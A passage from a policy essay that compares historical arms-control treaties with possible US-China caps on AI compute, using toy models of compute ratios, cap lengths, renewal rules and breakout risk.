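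The critics gained influence over the next decade. Meanwhile, countries competed to build cruisers, whose total tonnage the treaty did not limit. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers and gave Japan better ratios for some kinds of ships and parity in submarines, but the officers who opposed limits remained dissatisfied. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. It then asked for a "common upper limit," which would have given all three navies the same ceiling. Britain and the United States refused, and Japan walked out of the talks in January 1936.

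Japan gained little from its freedom to build because, as Katō Tomosaburō had recognized, the United States could build faster. Japan built the *Yamato*, the largest battleship in history, but could not match the 70% expansion of the American fleet that Congress authorized in 1940.

A Chinese official who expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia is in a similar position to his, and might accept an unequal ceiling because open competition would be worse. But the later history should worry Americans who offer one, because a ratio that one generation of officials accepts as realistic can look to the next like a mark of inferiority, especially if their country has grown stronger. China would also lack an obvious equivalent of the Pacific bases. A promise about the use of AI in a conflict over Taiwan might be one, but compliance would be much harder to check than the presence of a fortress.

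### Unequal and equal numbers of missiles

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced an interim agreement in May 1972 that froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years. The agreement left the Soviet Union with nearly 40% more launchers than the United States.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers allowed by SALT I, 1972 | 1,710 | About 2,350 |
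| Launchers and heavy bombers held in 1979 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| SALT II ceiling on both, from the end of 1981 | 2,250 | 2,250 |

President Richard Nixon could accept the gap because the agreement left out weapons in which America led. The United States had more heavy bombers and had begun to put several warheads on each missile, each aimed at a different target, so it had more than twice as many warheads. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, also pointed out that the Soviet Union was building new launchers and the United States was not, so a freeze stopped only the Soviet program.

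Senator Henry Jackson expected the Soviets to overtake the United States in warheads once they learned to put several on each missile, because they had more missiles. When Congress approved SALT I in September 1972, Jackson secured an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit America to fewer intercontinental weapons than the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested their first multiple-warhead missiles the following year.

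In 1974 President Gerald Ford and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal limits of 2,400, this time including bombers. SALT II, signed in June 1979, kept that limit at first and lowered it to 2,250 from the end of 1981. To meet the lower limit, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 weapons and the United States 33.

American critics still objected to the treaty, even though it set equal totals for both sides. The Soviet Union could keep 308 very large missiles of a kind the United States was not allowed to build, and the critics thought these could destroy American missiles in their silos. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote. The treaty never took effect, although both sides mostly kept to its limits for several years.

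Jackson's rule would help China if applied to compute, because China is now the country with less. China could cite the US Senate's own position to oppose any treaty that gave it a lower limit. The Soviet experience suggests that Washington might respond by proposing equal limits on the number of chips, which would hide a difference in their performance. If each country could hold 10 million AI chips regardless of performance, the American chips would do several times as much computing at first. But the American advantage would shrink as Chinese chips improved, just as the advantage in warheads did.

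### Which beliefs lead to which proposal

The breakout example can be used to compare the main proposals. The United States starts with 7 units of compute and China with 1. Any cap lasts three years. China can make 1 unit a year during those three years and 5 a year afterwards, while the United States can make 3 a year throughout. In the last row, American companies also sell China 1 unit a year during the cap.

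| Deal | US / China when the cap ends | Ratio | US / China three years later | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 16 / 4 | 4.0 | 25 / 19 | 1.3 |
| Freeze | 7 / 1 | 7.0 | 16 / 16 | 1.0 |
| Ratio of 5:3 (ceilings of 7 and 4.2) | 7 / 4 | 1.75 | 16 / 19 | 0.84 |
| Equal ceiling of 7 | 7 / 4 | 1.75 | 16 / 19 | 0.84 |
| Equal ceiling of 7, with chip sales | 7 / 7 | 1.0 | 16 / 22 | 0.73 |

Without chip sales, the equal ceiling and the 5:3 ratio have the same result, because China cannot make enough chips to reach either limit. In a short agreement, Washington could grant China formal parity without giving up any additional compute, and spare Beijing the humiliation that Japanese officers felt.

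The choice between a freeze and no cap depends on whether the years during the cap or after it matter more. An American who thinks compute stocks during the cap will decide the contest should prefer a freeze, which keeps the ratio at seven instead of four. An American who cares more about how fast each country can build after the cap should prefer no cap. A Chinese official with either belief would make the opposite choice. If compute ratios were all that mattered, both governments would prefer a freeze to no cap only if Washington cared more about the near future and Beijing cared more about the later years. In the usual arguments against a cap, Washington cares more about the later years and Beijing about the near future.

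All of this assumes that China starts building faster than the United States. If China stayed at 1 unit a year, the freeze would leave it further behind at both dates, with a final ratio of 4.0 instead of 3.6.

A government's decision to sign may also depend on whether it fears AI itself. In the next table, "documented" means someone has publicly taken the position, and "inferred" means the position follows from the belief.

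| Belief | American position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks matter most | Freeze (inferred) or a favorable ratio (documented as export policy by AI Frontiers) | Parity, or no cap if Washington offers only a freeze (inferred) |
| Building speed matters most, and China will be faster later | No cap, or one that also limits factories (inferred) | Freeze that leaves factories free (inferred) |
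| Building speed matters most, and China will stay slower | Slowing down is affordable (inferred) | Parity with chip sales (inferred) |
| Superintelligence would endanger everyone | The same ban for all (documented by Scher and colleagues and RealClearWire) | Shared red lines (documented for some scientists, not for the government) |
| A general limit would cost too much | Narrow coordination only (documented by Townhall) | Development first (documented for Gao Wen) |

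Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect pacing to hand China victory misread Beijing's capabilities, which gives some support to the belief that the United States can safely slow down. The title refers to the 1960 presidential campaign, when John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. In September 1961, American intelligence concluded that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, fewer than America had. By the time of SALT I, however, the Soviet Union did have more launchers. Even if today's fear of Chinese chip factories is equally exaggerated, anyone relying on that would still have to estimate how many years it will remain so.

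## How long a cap lasts and how it ends

China would have to accept the ratio between the two countries' compute ceilings for as long as a cap lasted, and once the cap ended, the United States would have to face whatever China had prepared. The rule for ending the cap would also affect how much latent capacity each country builds.

### Five ways to set the length

| Rule | If the two governments cannot agree | Likely effect on latent capacity |
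|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The cap ends on a known date | Both countries time new factories and power plants for that date |
| Renewal by consent | The cap ends | Both prepare before each decision |
| Automatic renewal | The cap continues unless one side objects | Less preparation, until an objection looks likely |
| Indefinite, with a right to withdraw | The cap continues until one side gives notice | Each keeps ready whatever takes longer to build than the notice period |
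| Ceiling that rises when AI systems pass safety tests | The ceiling stays where it is | Both stay ready, because nobody knows the date |

If a chip factory takes three years to build, a company under a fixed five-year cap can start building after two years and open the factory the day the limits end. The other government would see the construction in satellite images and order its own factory, so the last three years could resemble a race even if nobody broke a rule.

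Automatic renewal and renewal by consent differ most when a government is undecided or distracted. In an invented example, each government independently has a 60% chance of wanting to continue, a 10% chance of wanting to stop and a 30% chance of having no settled view. A cap that continues unless one of them objects has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of surviving, compared with 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% for a cap that needs both to agree. The lower chance gives both countries much more reason to build in advance of the cap ending.

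If either country can leave an indefinite cap on three months' notice, neither can count on more than three months of restraint.

Tying increases in the ceiling to safety tests would give the country that wants a higher ceiling a reason to fund safety research, but also to press for easy tests. Its rival would have a reason to dispute the results. If both countries had to accept the results, either could block an increase.

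### The Iran agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The limits were set to last for different periods, according to the text in USIP's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal* (2015). Centrifuges are machines that concentrate the kind of uranium used in reactors and bombs.

| Limit or duty | Length |
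|---|---|
| Some restrictions on research into better centrifuges | 8 years |
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of an old type, enriching uranium at the main site | 10 years |
| Uranium enriched to 3.67% at most, with a stock of up to 300 kilograms | 15 years |
| Surveillance of key centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
| No nuclear weapons | No end date |

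Iran's breakout time was how long it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (Iran Watch, 2015), President Barack Obama said the deal would lengthen it from two or three months to at least a year. He also said that by years 13 to 15 of the deal, better centrifuges could have cut it "almost down to zero," though the State Department later said he had not meant it that way. He argued that the United States would still have gained more than a decade of warning, and that a later president would know more about the program and could act.

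A plan leaked in 2016 gave critics more exact figures. It would let Iran start replacing its old centrifuges in January 2027 with 2,500 to 3,500 machines up to five times as efficient (CBS News, *AP: Confidential document eases Iran nuke constraints*). If 2,500 machines each worked five times as fast, Iran would enrich uranium about 2.5 times as fast, and a breakout time of 12 months would fall to about five. American officials replied that the decline would be gradual, because the limit on the uranium stock lasted until year 15. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13, while the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks* put it at a few weeks or less.

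President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Trump, 2018), he called its expiry dates "totally unacceptable" and predicted that other countries in the region would want weapons ready by the time Iran had them. He also complained about Iran's missiles, its allies and the inspections. Inspectors had verified that Iran was complying, according to the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance*. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and in February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put its breakout time at about 12 days, several years before the late 2020s, when some Americans had feared it would become short.

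A compute cap could fail in the same way if an American president decided that China would be too strong when the cap ended. Chinese negotiators would presumably remember that Trump could leave the Iran agreement by signing a memorandum, because the Senate had not ratified it as a treaty.

The agreement also had an unusual penalty called snapback. If one party reported a serious violation, the UN Security Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the old sanctions lifted. Otherwise the sanctions returned, so no country could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered the process on August 28, 2025. China and Russia proposed a delay, but the Council did not adopt it (Security Council Report, 2025). The UN sanctions returned in September, along with a ban on enrichment (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*).

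China and Russia rejected the result, arguing in a joint letter with Iran that the Europeans had no standing to use the mechanism and that every provision had ended on October 18, 2025, as originally scheduled (Free Press Journal's *Iran, China, Russia Write To UN Declaring Nuclear Deal With Tehran Terminated*). Washington and Beijing therefore disagreed about whether the limits still applied. If they disagreed this way about a compute cap, each country could build more chips and accuse the other of cheating.

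### New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It had a ten-year term that could be extended by up to five years, and either country could leave on three months' notice, according to the text in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

The treaty restricted some latent capacity by limiting each country to 800 missile launchers and bombers, including those not in service. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that this ceiling was meant to prevent a breakout using spare launchers. But warheads in storage did not count, as TASS notes, and both countries could modernize their weapons. When the treaty ended, each could load stored warheads onto missiles it already had.

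The dispute over how long New START should last began years before it expired. The Obama administration briefly considered an early extension in 2016 but did not raise it with Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The first Trump administration wanted a broader agreement that included China. Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty for the full five years in February 2021, two days before it would have expired.

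Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. In September 2025 it offered to keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty ended, but the United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that no talks were under way when that period ended in August.

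Trump still wants a better treaty that includes China. But China has less reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November and announced no arms-control negotiations (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

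New START shows the danger of a renewal that needs both sides to act, because Washington could end the limits simply by doing nothing. A compute cap with the same rule could lapse because one government hoped for a better deal or was busy with an election.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognized five nuclear powers, including China, and barred every other member from acquiring nuclear weapons. Early American and Soviet drafts had no end date. Italy and West Germany, among others, were reluctant to give up the weapons forever when the nuclear powers promised only to negotiate about disarmament. The compromise was a 25-year term starting in 1970, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

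At the 1995 conference, Indonesia and several other countries proposed extending the treaty 25 years at a time, which would have let countries without nuclear weapons keep asking for progress on disarmament in return for renewal. The United States, Russia and their allies wanted an indefinite extension. More than 100 countries, a majority, sponsored that option, and the conference adopted it without a vote on May 11.

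In return, the nuclear powers accepted stronger reviews every five years, a goal of completing a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East still has no such zone. Countries without nuclear weapons could still complain at reviews but could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire.

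If a compute cap gave China the lower ceiling, China would be in the position of the non-nuclear states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would have good reason to insist on regular renewals, because under an indefinite cap its only leverage would be withdrawal. Majority rule settled the treaty's extension in 1995, but it couldn't settle the extension of a cap between two countries, because both would have to agree.

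### What the AI drafts say about ending

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years. Amendments would need consensus on the governing council, so either the United States or China could veto a change the other wanted.

A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still attack its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these exit terms go beyond the precedents they found. The terms would also be very hard to enforce against either of the two leading members. Other options Scher and colleagues mention are mutual kill switches inside the chips, licenses that several countries must keep renewing,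 and putting important data centers in third countries that could seize them. A kill switch would disable existing chips after a breakout, but the country could still make new chips without kill switches.

The draft suggests some conditions for lifting the limits but doesn't define a test for any of them. Researchers might need a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that their methods would work for superintelligence. Governments might also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. The draft says a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might be too short, and it recommends being ready for one that lasts decades.

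*A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments build stable international institutions and scientists learn to make advanced AI controllable.

### A short cap and a long one

In this example, the United States starts with 7 units of compute and China with 1, and a cap freezes both. Without a cap, American suppliers add 3 units a year. China can add 1 unit a year for the first three years, 2 in the fourth, 3 in the fifth, 4 in the sixth, and 5 a year from the seventh. Its factories keep improving on that schedule even while the cap lasts.

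| Length of cap | Ratio when the cap ends | Ratio on that date without a cap | When China draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | – | – | Year 12 |
| 2 years | 7.0 | 4.3 | Year 10 |
| 4 years | 7.0 | 3.2 | Middle of year 9 |
| 8 years | 7.0 | 1.3 | Year 11 |
| 10 years | 7.0 | 1.1 | Year 13 |

The two-year cap ends while America is still building faster than China, so the American lead in units grows for two more years and China needs eight years to draw level. China does narrow the seven-to-one ratio quickly, however. A cap of four or five years is worst for the United States, because it covers all the years in which America would have extended its lead and none of those in which China would have reduced it. A nine-year cap does not change the date of parity, and a longer one delays it.

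The short cap protects the American lead less well if China can get chips from elsewhere when the cap ends. If China bought an extra 4 units in the third year, it would catch up in year 8 instead of year 10. A short cap gives China little freedom if both governments keep renewing it.

China would lose the most from a long cap if its factories would otherwise have brought it close to parity. After eight years under the cap, it would still have a seventh of America's compute, rather than the roughly three-quarters it would have had without one. A long cap would instead help China if America's compute lead would otherwise have grown, as in Rhodium Group's scenario of strict American enforcement and slow Chinese production.

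Whether American fears about a long cap are justified depends just as much on what American suppliers do. If they also used eight years to raise their capacity to 5 units a year, China would never catch up. If investors lost interest and American capacity fell to 1 unit a year, China would catch up only a year and a half after the limits ended.

Nobody knows when, or whether, Chinese factories will reach American speed. An American government that chose a five-year cap as a cautious compromise might therefore be choosing the worst length.

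### Avoiding a sudden race

Limiting growth for a few years after the cap could make its end less abrupt. Suppose that after the four-year cap, each country may add at most 2 units of compute a year for four years. China then catches up in year 11 instead of the middle of year 9. Over those four years, the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 7 to 1.7, so China can see the gap closing. If the limit were instead 50% growth a year, it would bind only China, whose stock is small, and China would not catch up until year 15.

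A growth limit is part of the agreement, so a country that could abandon the cap could abandon the growth limit too. Inspections would have to continue for as long as the growth limit lasted. The Iran nuclear agreement sensibly had surveillance of centrifuge parts last ten years longer than the main limit on centrifuges. A compute treaty could similarly let the cap rise while inspectors kept counting chips as they left the factory.

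Staged release could also combine dates with tests. Under the Iran agreement, some remaining sanctions were to end after eight years, or sooner if inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. A cap like this would guarantee China a higher ceiling by a certain date, and good safety results could bring that date forward. But the ceiling would rise by then even if the safety research had failed. A cap that depended only on tests would avoid that problem, but China might never get the higher ceiling.

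Advance notice helps only if it is long enough for the other country to respond. Twelve months would be long enough to install chips in finished data centers, but not to build a chip factory. Two years would be better, and Japan gave that much before leaving the Washington naval treaty. A compute treaty should also make the full notice period start again after any suspension. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its three-month notice a day before it took effect. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day.

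Extending the cap to chip factories would do the most to prevent a race. If the four-year cap in the example also froze the factories' capacity, the whole contest would start four years late, and China would draw level in year 16. But Beijing would give up the growth it was counting on, and the freeze would have to bind Taiwan too. Scher and colleagues would let factories keep running but would track every new AI chip and ban research into more efficient ones. While it lasted, that ban would preserve Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in chip design.

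Negotiators could instead limit only the equipment that stacks high-bandwidth memory and joins it to processors, since most of that memory goes into AI chips. China could then keep expanding its production of chips for phones and cars. But high-bandwidth memory is Huawei's main shortage, so Beijing might see the limit as another American export control. Beijing would be more likely to agree if the treaty let China's production of this memory grow by a fixed amount each year.
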